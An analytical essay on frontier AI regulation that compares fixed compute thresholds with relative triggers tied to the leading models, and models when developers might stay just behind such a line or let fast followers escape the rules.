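# Strategic gaming and fast followers under AI rules that track the leading models

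## What a relative trigger is and where such rules exist

Frontier AI regulation deals with the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments in the European Union and the United States have placed duties on the companies that develop these models, and several companies have voluntarily adopted similar duties. For example, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most capable models, but not developers of small ones, to notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

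Every such rule needs a trigger, which is a test that decides which models the rule covers. The line is the level at which the trigger applies at a given moment. Most triggers now in law use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual lines are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter because it correlates with what a model can do, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. They think it is too crude a proxy for risk to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

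A fixed numerical threshold becomes outdated as the industry advances. Training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five a year over the past decade, according to the estimate that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses as its starting point. Some rules and proposals therefore define coverage by comparison with the best existing models, so the threshold rises whenever the leader, the developer of the most advanced model, improves on it. A developer's duties then depend on what its rivals build, which changes its incentives. A fast follower, a company that reaches the leader's earlier capabilities soon afterwards and usually at lower cost, may have no duties for a model as capable as one for which the leader had the full set a year or two before.

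### Fixed and relative triggers

A fixed trigger, or floor, covers a model when

C ≥ F

where C is the model's training compute and F is a stated amount. With F at 10^26 FLOP, the rule covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and it would still cover the same model in 2035, whatever anyone else had built by then.

A floor can be based on ability rather than compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, at one stage also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes that clause as an attempt to future-proof the bill against more efficient training methods. The clause compares one model with another, but the comparison is fixed to 2024, so the leader's later progress doesn't affect it.

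Relative triggers lack such an anchor. They come in three main kinds.

**Distance rules** cover every model within a stated factor k of the leader:

C ≥ C(leader) / k

Suppose k is 10 and the leader trained its largest model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The line is then 5 × 10^25, so the rule covers a rival's model trained with 10^26. A year later the leader trains a model with four times as much compute, 2 × 10^27. The line rises to 2 × 10^26, and the rule no longer covers the rival's unchanged model.

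**Time-lag rules** cover every model no more than a stated time L behind the best:

P ≥ B(t − L)

Here P is the model's score on some measure of ability, t is today's date and B is the best score any model had reached by the date in brackets. Suppose L is 12 months, and the best model scored 60 in December 2025 and 80 in December 2026. In December 2026 the threshold is 60, so a follower's model that scores 65 is in scope. If the best score had reached 66 by March 2026, the follower's model falls out of scope in March 2027.

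**Ranking rules** cover a stated number N of models or developers:

rank ≤ N

Under a top-five rule, if six developers' best models score 90, 85, 80, 78, 70 and 66, the threshold is 70. If a new developer then releases a model that scores 75, the developer at 70 drops to sixth place and out of scope, even though the leader's score has not changed. A rule that covers a share of models is odder still, because adding weak models widens its scope. The top tenth of 50 models is five, but if 50 weak models enter the market, the rule covers ten.

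These rules differ in how well a company can predict the threshold. Under a time-lag rule, a company can work out the threshold for the next twelve months from the past year's results, as long as those results are public. Under a distance rule, the threshold depends on the leader's current largest run, whose size the leader may keep secret, and a developer planning a model today cannot know how large the leader's next run will be. Kumar and Manning's version reduces this uncertainty by having a regulator measure the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. For that period, the rule would cover any new model at least a tenth as large. They refer readers to Appendix A of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, for the earlier discussion of thresholds tied to the frontier.

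The quantity that matters most for incentives is time in scope: how long a model of a given ability stays covered before the leader's progress carries the line past it. For a time-lag rule this is simply L, counted from the date on which the leader first reached that ability and surpassed it. For a distance rule it depends on the leader's pace. If the leader's compute grows by a factor g each year, and a model has d times less compute than the leader's, then

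time in scope = log(k/d) / log(g) years

With k at 10 and g at 4, a model with as much compute as the leader's (d = 1) stays in scope for about 20 months. A model with a fifth of the leader's compute stays in scope for six months. If the leader's compute stops growing, both stay in scope indefinitely. No such formula exists for ranking rules, because the time a model stays in scope depends on how many competitors overtake it.

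A rule can also apply its test once, when a developer trains or releases a model, or keep applying it afterwards. If the test applies only once, the duties attached to a covered model last for the model's life, and time in scope is the period during which a new model of the same ability would also be covered.

### Why anyone would want the line to move

One argument for a relative trigger is that it moves with the leading model and so, unlike a fixed threshold, keeps attention on models above the current frontier. Heim and Koessler sort models into those above, at and below the frontier, and they treat the first group as the most important to include because these models may have dangerous abilities that no one has seen before. When President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a fixed reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, it was probably above every existing model. Kumar and Manning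 cite estimates that two publicly available models had crossed it by April 2025.

As chips get cheaper and training methods become more efficient, a given amount of compute and a given level of ability come within reach of smaller organisations each year. Heim and Koessler expect a fixed threshold to cover startups and academic groups over time, which would raise the cost of oversight. A relative threshold would exempt those groups.

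Both arguments assume that the risk comes from the newest models. If a model becomes dangerous at some absolute level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it does not become safer just because someone else has trained a better one. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that whether a relative line beats an absolute one depends on whether risk comes from the amount of compute itself or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The relative view has some merit, since society may adapt and defenders may use newer models to guard against older ones. But a relative trigger releases older models from the rules as fast as the leader advances, whether or not society has adapted by then.

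### How many models each kind of trigger would cover

The administrative case for relative triggers rests largely on Kumar and Manning's forecast of April 2025. They fitted their model to the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models. They then projected the world's total compute for AI work, using a median growth rate of 4.1 times a year. That rate is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4 times) and the historical trend in the database (6.3 times). They gave the forecast three times as much weight, which they call a subjective choice. They assigned 40 percent of the total compute to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent to training those for release in 2027 and 2028.

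Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models. In each simulated year, the largest model uses between 5 and 50 percent of it. The split across size classes follows the historical pattern, in which models within a factor of ten of the year's largest use roughly 90 percent of the compute. The simulation fills each size class with randomly drawn models until the compute allotted to that class runs out. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

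Their median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval from 45 to 148. For the EU's lower line of 10^25 FLOP the median is 165. Against this they set a steady 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. The comparison flatters the relative trigger, because the 81 is a running total and the 14 to 16 is a yearly count. Subtracting each year's median total from the next gives a rough like-for-like figure:

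| Year | Running total above 10^26 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 24 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 47 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 81 | 34 | 15 |

On these numbers, the distance rule covers twice as many new models as the floor in 2025. The two counts cross in 2026, and by 2028 the distance rule covers fewer than half as many. The workload argument therefore holds, but only for later years. It also depends on whether duties last. A regulator that tests each model once and supervises it for life would be supervising about 60 models by the end of 2028 under the distance rule, against 81 under the floor.

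The flat projection of 14 to 16 models calls for some caution, because a roughly constant count follows almost automatically from the simulation's assumptions. Kumar and Manning draw the largest model's share of compute, and the split across size classes, from the same ranges in every year from 2025 to 2028. The historical counts varied more: 7 models came within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four fall inside the simulation's 90 percent intervals, but the intervals are wide (5 to 34 for 2021, for example).

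For 2024, Kumar and Manning fixed the largest model at the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was smaller than the previous year's largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. The median count of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 31, about double that of any later year. When the largest model stops growing and others keep growing, a rule based on distance from the largest covers more models. The number of companies under such a rule therefore depends heavily on one company's decision about the size of one training run.

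The database also includes only models that meet some test of notability, such as heavy citation or a training cost above $1 million, so Kumar and Manning treat their medians as tending to be low. The undercount should be small near the frontier, where nearly every model is notable, and larger further down. So the count for a fixed threshold becomes more of an underestimate as the frontier moves further above it.

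### Who moves the line

Heim and Koessler describe two ways to update a compute threshold. The law can state a value and task a regulator with revising it, or it can define a value that changes automatically, such as the compute of the largest model or one order of magnitude less. They say the EU and the Biden order both took the first approach. They express no strong preference, but would want regulators to be able to adjust even an automatic threshold.

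Their reasons for raising the line are better knowledge of which models are harmless and concern for small companies. Their reasons for lowering it are more malicious users, a society slow to adapt, and more efficient training methods, which let a model below the old line do what only models above it could do before. A distance rule in compute responds to none of these. It follows the largest training run, so in most years the line rises. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold in a year while training efficiency doubles. The line rises fourfold in raw FLOP, and a model exactly on it is as capable as one trained a year earlier with eight times the old line's compute. The models that escape the rule therefore become more capable faster than the compute figures suggest.

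Leaving revision to officials has other weaknesses. The Institute for Law & AI paper notes that agencies can rewrite a definition far faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and usually know the subject better, but that their definitions are easier to challenge in court. Drafters may also let officials revise only part of a threshold. Under the last version of SB 1047, a state agency could have revised the compute figure starting in 2027, but changing the accompanying $100 million floor on training cost would have required a new act. Officials with the power to update a threshold may also not use it. Heim and Koessler wanted a review at least every couple of months, which few rule-making bodies could sustain.

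### The law as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines a relative definition with a fixed number. Article 51 regulates a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(64), a model has these capabilities if it is at least as capable as the "most advanced" general-purpose models on record. Heim and Koessler read the "most advanced" models as a set that changes over time. They argue that if the legislators had meant the most advanced models on a particular day, legal certainty would have required them to name the day.

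Article 51 then presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. That threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, which Article 51(3) requires when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". Heim and Koessler read this as meaning that the threshold should rise with the frontier. But the same paragraph gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for amendment, and those would more naturally justify lowering it. The wording does not settle which consideration takes priority.

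About 30 publicly available models exceeded the presumption's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, when the largest had passed 10^26. As the leaders advance, more and more models will exceed that threshold but fall well short of the "most advanced" models in the definition, and their developers may try to rebut the presumption under Article 52(2). The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on criteria that include its number of users.

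American legislatures have preferred fixed thresholds. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 and the draft federal Great American AI Act all use 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in revenue. In SB 53, the compute threshold defines a frontier model, and the revenue threshold, which is annual and includes affiliates, identifies the large developers that carry the heaviest duties. Neither threshold depends on what other companies do. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but any change requires the legislature to act. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is roughly right, the number of models above the compute threshold will more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The revenue threshold will limit how many companies have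 the full duties for as long as few developers earn that much.

So far, time-lag rules exist as working definitions outside statute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and uses a similar one in its proposal for independent audits of AI companies. Under that definition, a general-purpose model or system is frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the state of the art across a wide range of benchmarks.

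The two definitions differ in ways that could matter. Under the Forum's definition, a model affects the threshold only once it is widely deployed, so a model that a developer keeps for internal use does not change it, however capable that model is. Brundage and colleagues refer to the state of the art without requiring wide deployment. They also include whole systems, meaning a model plus the software and tools around it, and they restrict their proposal to models whose weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) remain private. They add another relative tier within the frontier by recommending a basic level of audit for everyone in scope and, as a near-term goal, a stricter level for the companies closest to the top.

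Brundage and colleagues chose ability over compute because ability bears more directly on risk, and because compute had already become a poor proxy. Early rules focused on pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, but developers have since made much of their progress through later reinforcement learning and by letting models compute for longer while they answer. They acknowledge that a time lag has drawbacks. Compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why lawmakers keep choosing them. A specialised model with one dangerous skill can score badly on general benchmarks and so fall outside the rule. A slowdown in progress would also leave very few systems in scope. Suppose the best score rises only from 80 to 81 in a year. The threshold is then 80, so a follower at 79 is exempt even though its model is almost as good as the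 leader's. The effect may be temporary, since followers that reach the plateau come back into scope, possibly all at once.

The United States government has adopted a test that appears to be relative, but has not published it. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. However, its text does not tie the threshold to the leading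 model, and the agency could comply by using a fixed score.

The framework itself, which officials completed around the start of August, introduced the comparison with other models. People briefed on White House meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models, and companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside it. The same people said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". If that account is right, the trigger moves with the leading model, but the framework sets no capability gap, time lag or rank to determine which other models are covered.

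Outsiders cannot check the framework's thresholds because the White House declined to disclose its contents, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described the thresholds as unknown even to much of the industry. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of covered models as an open question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body able to catch a mistake.

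People disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an advocacy piece from a group opposed to the administration, points to events in June. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. Officially the approach is still self-regulation, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies signed a joint commitment on audits and internal controls in late September. The June events suggest that a company has reason to care whether its model counts as covered. The order lets a company ask the government about this while the model is still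 in development.

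## Why a developer might stay just behind the line

Under a relative trigger, a developer near the line can avoid the duties by being slightly less advanced. Whether this is profitable depends on how much the duties cost and how much business the developer loses by trailing the leader a little further.

### The choice in months and dollars

Let K be the cost of being covered, which includes the staff, testing, audits and security work that the duties require. Let s be the revenue a developer loses for each month it is behind the leader. Both figures are for one generation of models. If the line lies L months behind the leader and a developer is m months behind, it must fall back L − m months to leave the rule's scope. Falling back costs s × (L − m) and saves K, so the developer gains when

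L − m < K / s

K/s is a number of months, the longest retreat that the exemption would pay for.

Suppose the line is six months behind the leader and K is $90 million. The table shows what developers at different distances from the leader would lose by falling back to the line. Each would save the same $90 million.

| Months behind the leader now | Months to fall back | Revenue lost if s = $20 million | Revenue lost if s = $100 million |
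|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $100 million | $500 million |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | $90 million | $450 million |
| 3 | 3 | $60 million | $300 million |
| 5.1 | 0.9 | $18 million | $90 million |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | $10 million | $50 million |

If s is $20 million a month, K/s is 4.5 months, so every developer between 1.5 and 6 months behind gains by falling back. If s is $100 million a month, K/s is 0.9 months, so only developers between 5.1 and 6 months behind gain.

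Few companies would hold back a finished model for months to avoid paperwork, but the same arithmetic applies more plausibly to a developer that is already behind the line and deciding how hard to chase the leader. At s = $20 million, moving from just over six months behind to three months behind would bring in $60 million and cost $90 million in new duties. The developer would have to get within 1.5 months of the leader to recover the cost of those duties, even without counting the extra computing. So the line discourages small advances across it more than large ones.

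The leading developer can't get behind the line by slowing down, because the line slows down too. Any other developer can fall back without affecting the line, as long as the leader keeps its pace.

The model leaves a good deal out. It treats every month of lag as equally harmful, although the first month behind may lose a company its reputation as the best and the fifth may do little damage. If later months do less harm, developers near the line have more reason to hold back than the example suggests. The model also counts lost revenue when it should count lost profit. A company that keeps half of each extra dollar after paying for computing loses only $50 million in profit when it loses $100 million in revenue, which doubles the range in the second case to 1.8 months. On the other hand, a company that trails may also lose staff and investors, and a developer may benefit from coverage if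 its customers prefer a model that outsiders have checked.

The example also assumes that the developer knows where the line is. If the leader's largest training run or the government's threshold is secret, a cautious developer has to leave a margin. Suppose it aims to be seven months behind the leader instead of six. If each month of delay costs s = $100 million, the extra month alone costs more than the exemption saves, so no developer falls back. If s is $20 million, developers already more than 2.5 months behind still fall back.

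Finally, K may not be a lump sum. If a rule keeps applying its test after release, the duties end when the leader's progress moves the line past the model. Suppose the duties cost c a month. A developer m months behind the leader can release now and pay c a month for the next L − m months, or wait L − m months and lose s a month. Both costs cover the same number of months, so it waits if c is greater than s, whatever m is. Testing before release works like the lump sum in the table. Incident reporting and continuing security work are closer to a monthly charge, which a developer with large revenue would nearly always choose to pay.

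### Fixed and moving lines compared

A developer can stay below a fixed line only by holding constant whatever the rule measures. Suppose the floor is 10^26 FLOP and a developer's compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year. If it holds its next model just under the floor, it falls further behind its own plans every month. If staying under saves $90 million (K) and each month of delay costs $20 million (s), waiting is worthwhile for at most 4.5 months, in which time its compute would have grown by a factor of about 1.7. The developer might therefore trim a planned run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to just under the floor, but would go ahead with one of 2 × 10^26 and accept the duties. If s is $100 million, it would trim only plans of up to about 1.1 × 10^26. In either case, it crosses the floor at most a few months late, and the tactic is of no use after that.

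A moving line lets a developer stay just below it indefinitely. Under a distance rule with a factor of ten, the line is at 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the leader is at 5 × 10^26. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, the line reaches 2 × 10^26 after one year and 8 × 10^26 after two. A developer that starts at 4.9 × 10^25 can grow at the same rate and remain exempt throughout, though it would have passed the 10^26 floor in about six months. The loss from staying behind doesn't grow either. A company that would otherwise be three months behind the leader, but falls back to six, loses $60 million and saves $90 million in every generation.

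This matters more for safety than the money does. After two years, the exempt developer has a model with sixteen times the compute of its first one. If a dangerous ability appears at a given level of compute, the developer will reach that level about 20 months after the leader, without ever having had the leader's duties.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a floor measured in compute doesn't limit ability. A developer that stays just under 10^26 FLOP gives up only the gains from scale. It can still improve its training methods, and if these become twice as efficient each year, its exempt models improve too. In an early summary of expert workshops on how to define frontier AI, Toner and Fist expected strict duties tied to compute to push developers towards an easier evasion, creative accounting of how much compute they had used. They compared this with American businesses that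 split up large bank transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. A moving line doesn't remove that temptation, and it adds a way to stay exempt without accounting tricks.

### The European exemption for models that are behind

European law already contains a version of this reward. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and under Article 52(2) of the AI Act it can argue in the same notification that the model should not count as one with systemic risk. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider can use actual or forecast benchmark scores to try to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to change as capabilities increase, so the same model could fail this test one year and pass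 it in a later one purely because others had moved ahead.

The European Commission does not exempt a model because of its existing or planned safeguards, since in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks that the duties address. This is reasonable, because a company could otherwise escape supervision of its safeguards by asserting that they work. However, it means that a provider may get an exemption for weaker capabilities but not for stronger protections.

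The exemption is hard to get. The Act allows it only "exceptionally", the provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. Officials will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider seeking the exemption must still comply with the duties until the Commission accepts its case, and by then it has spent part of K.

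Timing is a further difficulty, particularly for fast followers. A provider is supposed to estimate its compute before the main training run begins and notify the European Commission within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold. The Commission will then consider whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. If a developer six months behind the leader gives notice at the start of a six-month run, it is forecasting a model about as good as the leader's present one. Under a literal reading of the test, the planned model would match the most advanced, although it will be half a year behind by release. A developer would need to trail the leader by more than its own training time to argue comfortably that its model is not among the most advanced.

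An exempt provider must also notify the Commission again if the facts behind its exemption change substantially, and officials can reverse the decision. A large improvement through later training would presumably count as such a change, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission can also later designate an exempt model on other criteria. A provider can still stay behind under these rules, but they make catching up more burdensome.

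*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the criteria as qualitative and says the Commission has broad discretion in interpreting them. That uncertainty makes seeking an exemption less valuable. If a provider puts its chance of success at one in three, a $90 million exemption is worth only $30 million to it when it plans its next model. With s at $20 million a month, it would fall back by at most 1.5 months to improve its case, compared with 4.5 months if the exemption were certain.

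No provider appears to have publicly confirmed using the route. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the procedure and the effect of each decision but doesn't name any cases. The French developer Mistral labels its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, a "General Purpose AI Model", but this doesn't show that Mistral argued the model out of the stricter class, because the label would also fit a model that never reached the threshold.

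Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites the European definition as a precedent and wants Congress to order a dynamic one, based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. Whether developers would then have a reason to stay behind would depend on how officials wrote the definition. If they tied coverage to specific dangerous abilities and updated the tests for them, a developer would gain nothing from a rival's progress. But Maldonado's concern about the growing number of covered models suggests that officials might keep the category small by comparing models with one another. American law would then also reward developers for staying behind.

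### What firms do at other thresholds

Economists have measured how companies behave near regulatory lines in other industries, which have many more firms and better records. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) studies these laws using data on all firms from 1995 to 2007. It adds the laws to a standard economic model in which more able managers run larger firms, and estimates how firm sizes, productivity and welfare would differ without the laws. In such a model, a manager who would otherwise employ 53 people may do better by stopping at 49.

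Garicano and colleagues inferred a cost equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, which for a firm of 50 is roughly the pay of one more employee. They nevertheless estimated that the economy lost 3.4 percent of GDP. The main losers were workers, and most of the gains went to small firms. Much of the loss came from rigid French wages, and they put it at 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The effect of rigid wages has no obvious counterpart among AI developers. The useful finding for them is that a modest cost can have large effects when it begins abruptly at a line and many firms are close to it.

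The French line stayed at 50, but Japan's fuel standards show what happens when a line moves. The government set each car's fuel-economy target by weight, in steps, with easier targets for heavier cars. At 1,520 kg, for example, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) examined all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. Ito and Sallee counted the cars in each 10 kg band of weight, fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps, and compared the count at each step with the curve's prediction.

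At 1,520 kg, Ito and Sallee found 3.75 times as many cars as the curve predicted, an excess of 285. They estimated that manufacturers had added about 115 kg to each of these extra cars, on average, to reach that weight. Across the market, about a tenth of cars gained an average of 110 kg in response to the rule. These estimates are probably low, because they assume that no manufacturer moved a car up by more than one step. The added weight undermined the standard by making the cars burn more fuel. It also made them more dangerous to other people on the road, a harm that Ito and Sallee put at around $1 billion a year.

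In 2009 the government introduced new standards with narrower steps at different weights, and the excess cars appeared at the new steps. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the clustering, since a preference among buyers for cars of exactly 1,520 kg would not have moved with the regulation. It also suggests that companies will follow a line when it moves. But manufacturers knew the new steps in advance, and the steps then did not change for years. Car makers can also control weight to within 10 kg. An AI developer can control its compute fairly closely and its release date very closely, but it cannot be sure how a model will score until it has trained it. If a relative trigger depends on test scores, developers that want to stay exempt will therefore probably spread out behind the line instead of gathering at it.

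Not every threshold has this effect. Earlier studies that Ito and Sallee review found that American livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit, and found suggestive evidence that companies did the same to avoid the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on financial reporting. Another found that firms moved to counties with looser air-pollution rules, but did not find that they manipulated their size to qualify for an exemption. Firms seem to adjust whatever is easiest to change. For an AI developer near a moving line, that is likely to be its release date or how much more it trains a model that is already good enough to sell.

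### Looking for the same pattern in AI

Nobody appears to have reported AI developers clustering below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but a cluster would be very hard to detect. There are few models to examine, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 24 in total would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, whereas the Japanese data cover more than a thousand cars a year. Developers also often don't publish their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If K/s is 4.5 months, the missing models would be those between 1 and 1.7 times the threshold, and estimates that are off by a factor of two would hide that gap.

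The laws are also recent, and the Commission has been able to enforce the European duties only since August 2026. Developers planned many of the models now on sale before they had much reason to respond. All the numerical lines in force are fixed, so even a clear cluster of models just below them would show that developers avoid coverage, which the experience of other industries already makes likely, but not that they stay just behind a line that moves.

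The Commission is best placed to look for developers staying just below the threshold. Providers that notify it must report their compute to two significant figures, so it should be able to tell whether few models fall just above 10^25 FLOP. It would not have these figures for models just below the threshold, because their providers don't have to notify it. The best opportunity to investigate would come if the Commission raised the threshold, because investigators could then check whether the gap moved with it, as it did in Japan.

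### Whether leading is worth more than compliance costs

There may also be no cluster because developers have no reason to form one. Leading models can earn enormous sums, and most current duties require little more than testing a model, writing down how the company manages risk and reporting what goes wrong. On this view, K is so small relative to s that no developer would give up even a week.

The evidence on K points the same way, though dollar estimates of what SB 53, RAISE or the European duties cost a frontier developer are scarce. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that companies already produce much of the information a disclosure law would demand, and that sharing it costs considerably less than creating it. They add that the state can lower the cost further by avoiding duplicate reports. A company that can prove it followed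 good practice may also face less risk in court, which would offset part of K. California wrote SB 53 after this report, and the law's main duties are disclosure duties of this kind.

European duties are heavier, since they include adversarial testing and risk assessment throughout the model's life. A developer that releases its model as open source has a further reason to avoid the classification, because it would lose its exemptions from some documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU. The difference has begun to show in enforcement. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models.

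To illustrate how much these costs could matter, suppose that each month behind the leader costs a developer one percent of its annual revenue, that a light set of duties costs $10 million (enough for twenty specialists at $500,000 each), and that a heavy set costs the $90 million used earlier. These figures are only illustrative. The smallest revenue in the table is $500 million, the level at which the American laws impose their heaviest duties, and the largest represents companies at the top of the market.

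| Annual revenue | s | K/s with light duties | K/s with heavy duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | 2 months | 18 months |
| $5 billion | $50 million | 6 days | 1.8 months |
| $50 billion | $500 million | less than a day | 5 days |

The objection holds for the largest companies. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would not fall back by even a week to avoid the heavy duties. A developer with revenue of $500 million would accept a two-month delay to avoid the light duties, and would fall back from any position inside a six-month line to avoid the heavy ones. Small companies that have only just come within reach of the frontier have the most reason to stay behind, and they would also find the added costs hardest to bear.

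American lawmakers have removed much of this temptation, perhaps without intending to, because their revenue threshold exempts the companies for which K/s would be largest. The European presumption has no revenue threshold, and its penalties can take a larger share of a small company's turnover. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is therefore 15 percent of turnover. But providers outside the systemic-risk class can also be fined for a breach, so K should include only the additional risk of a fine that comes with being in that class.

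The assumption that a month costs one percent of revenue is the weakest part of the calculation. A follower that sells a cheap model to customers who don't need the best one may lose far less from trailing, whatever its size, while a company competing for the most demanding users may lose far more.

### Duties that take time or create liability

So far K has been an amount of money that stays the same however large the developer is, which is why it becomes negligible for the richest ones. A mandatory delay works differently. If a rule makes covered developers wait d months before they release a model, the wait costs each of them s × d, and the condition for falling back becomes

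L − m < K / s + d

The delay adds d months to the range whatever the value of s. A one-month wait would extend the earlier range from 0.9 months to 1.9 when s is $100 million, and from less than a day to slightly over a month for the developer with $50 billion in revenue and light duties. This is because a developer two weeks inside the line can wait a month as a covered company or two weeks as an exempt one. High revenue doesn't change this, since it makes both waits more expensive in the same proportion.

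The voluntary American framework comes close to this, since its trigger appears to be relative and early government access can last up to 30 days. A developer that runs the government's tests alongside its own will lose less than a month. But the June export controls on two of Anthropic's models showed how much a government decision could harm a developer near the frontier. In Europe, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. If a company expected either government to use these powers mainly against the most advanced models, it would have a reason to let another developer go first, even if the paperwork were no burden.

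Liability can have a similar effect if it grows with a developer's sales. Suppose a law made developers of covered models pay for certain harms without proof of fault, and the expected cost was two percent of annual revenue. If each month behind costs one percent of annual revenue, K/s is two months for a developer of any size. A law that gave covered developers a defence in court when they met its standards would reduce K, and might make some developers prefer to be covered.

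Legislators therefore face a trade-off if they combine strong frontier duties with a relative trigger. Toner and Fist recommended starting with requirements to give the government information, partly because a heavier burden might drive developers to build systems outside the rules. They also preferred a definition of the frontier that moves as the field advances. These recommendations fit together because a moving line does little harm when the duties are light. If lawmakers keep that line and later add licences, waiting periods or strict liability, staying behind it could become worthwhile even for developers that can easily afford to comply.

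## How followers copy the frontier and when the copies escape the rules

Most developers that trail the leader do so because they have less money, fewer chips or a later start, not because they are trying to avoid a rule. A relative trigger exempts them anyway once they are far enough behind. Whether it exempts a particular model depends on how long the developer took to match the leader's earlier work and how long the rule keeps that level of ability in scope. Copying shortens the delay, but it can also use so little compute that a rule based on compute does not cover the copy.

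### Waiting for training to get cheaper

The simplest way to catch up is to wait. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain such falls with a model in which performance depends on investment:

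p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function f rises over time as chips and algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues use "access effect" for the falling cost of reaching a given performance, and "performance effect" for the rising performance that a given sum buys. The access effect lets followers reproduce what the leader has already done, while the performance effect lets the leader improve further.

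Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. If the leader spends $100 million on each model and a follower spends $10 million, the follower will match the leader's present model in about 22 months. By then, the leader's new $100 million model would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the follower is still about 22 months behind.

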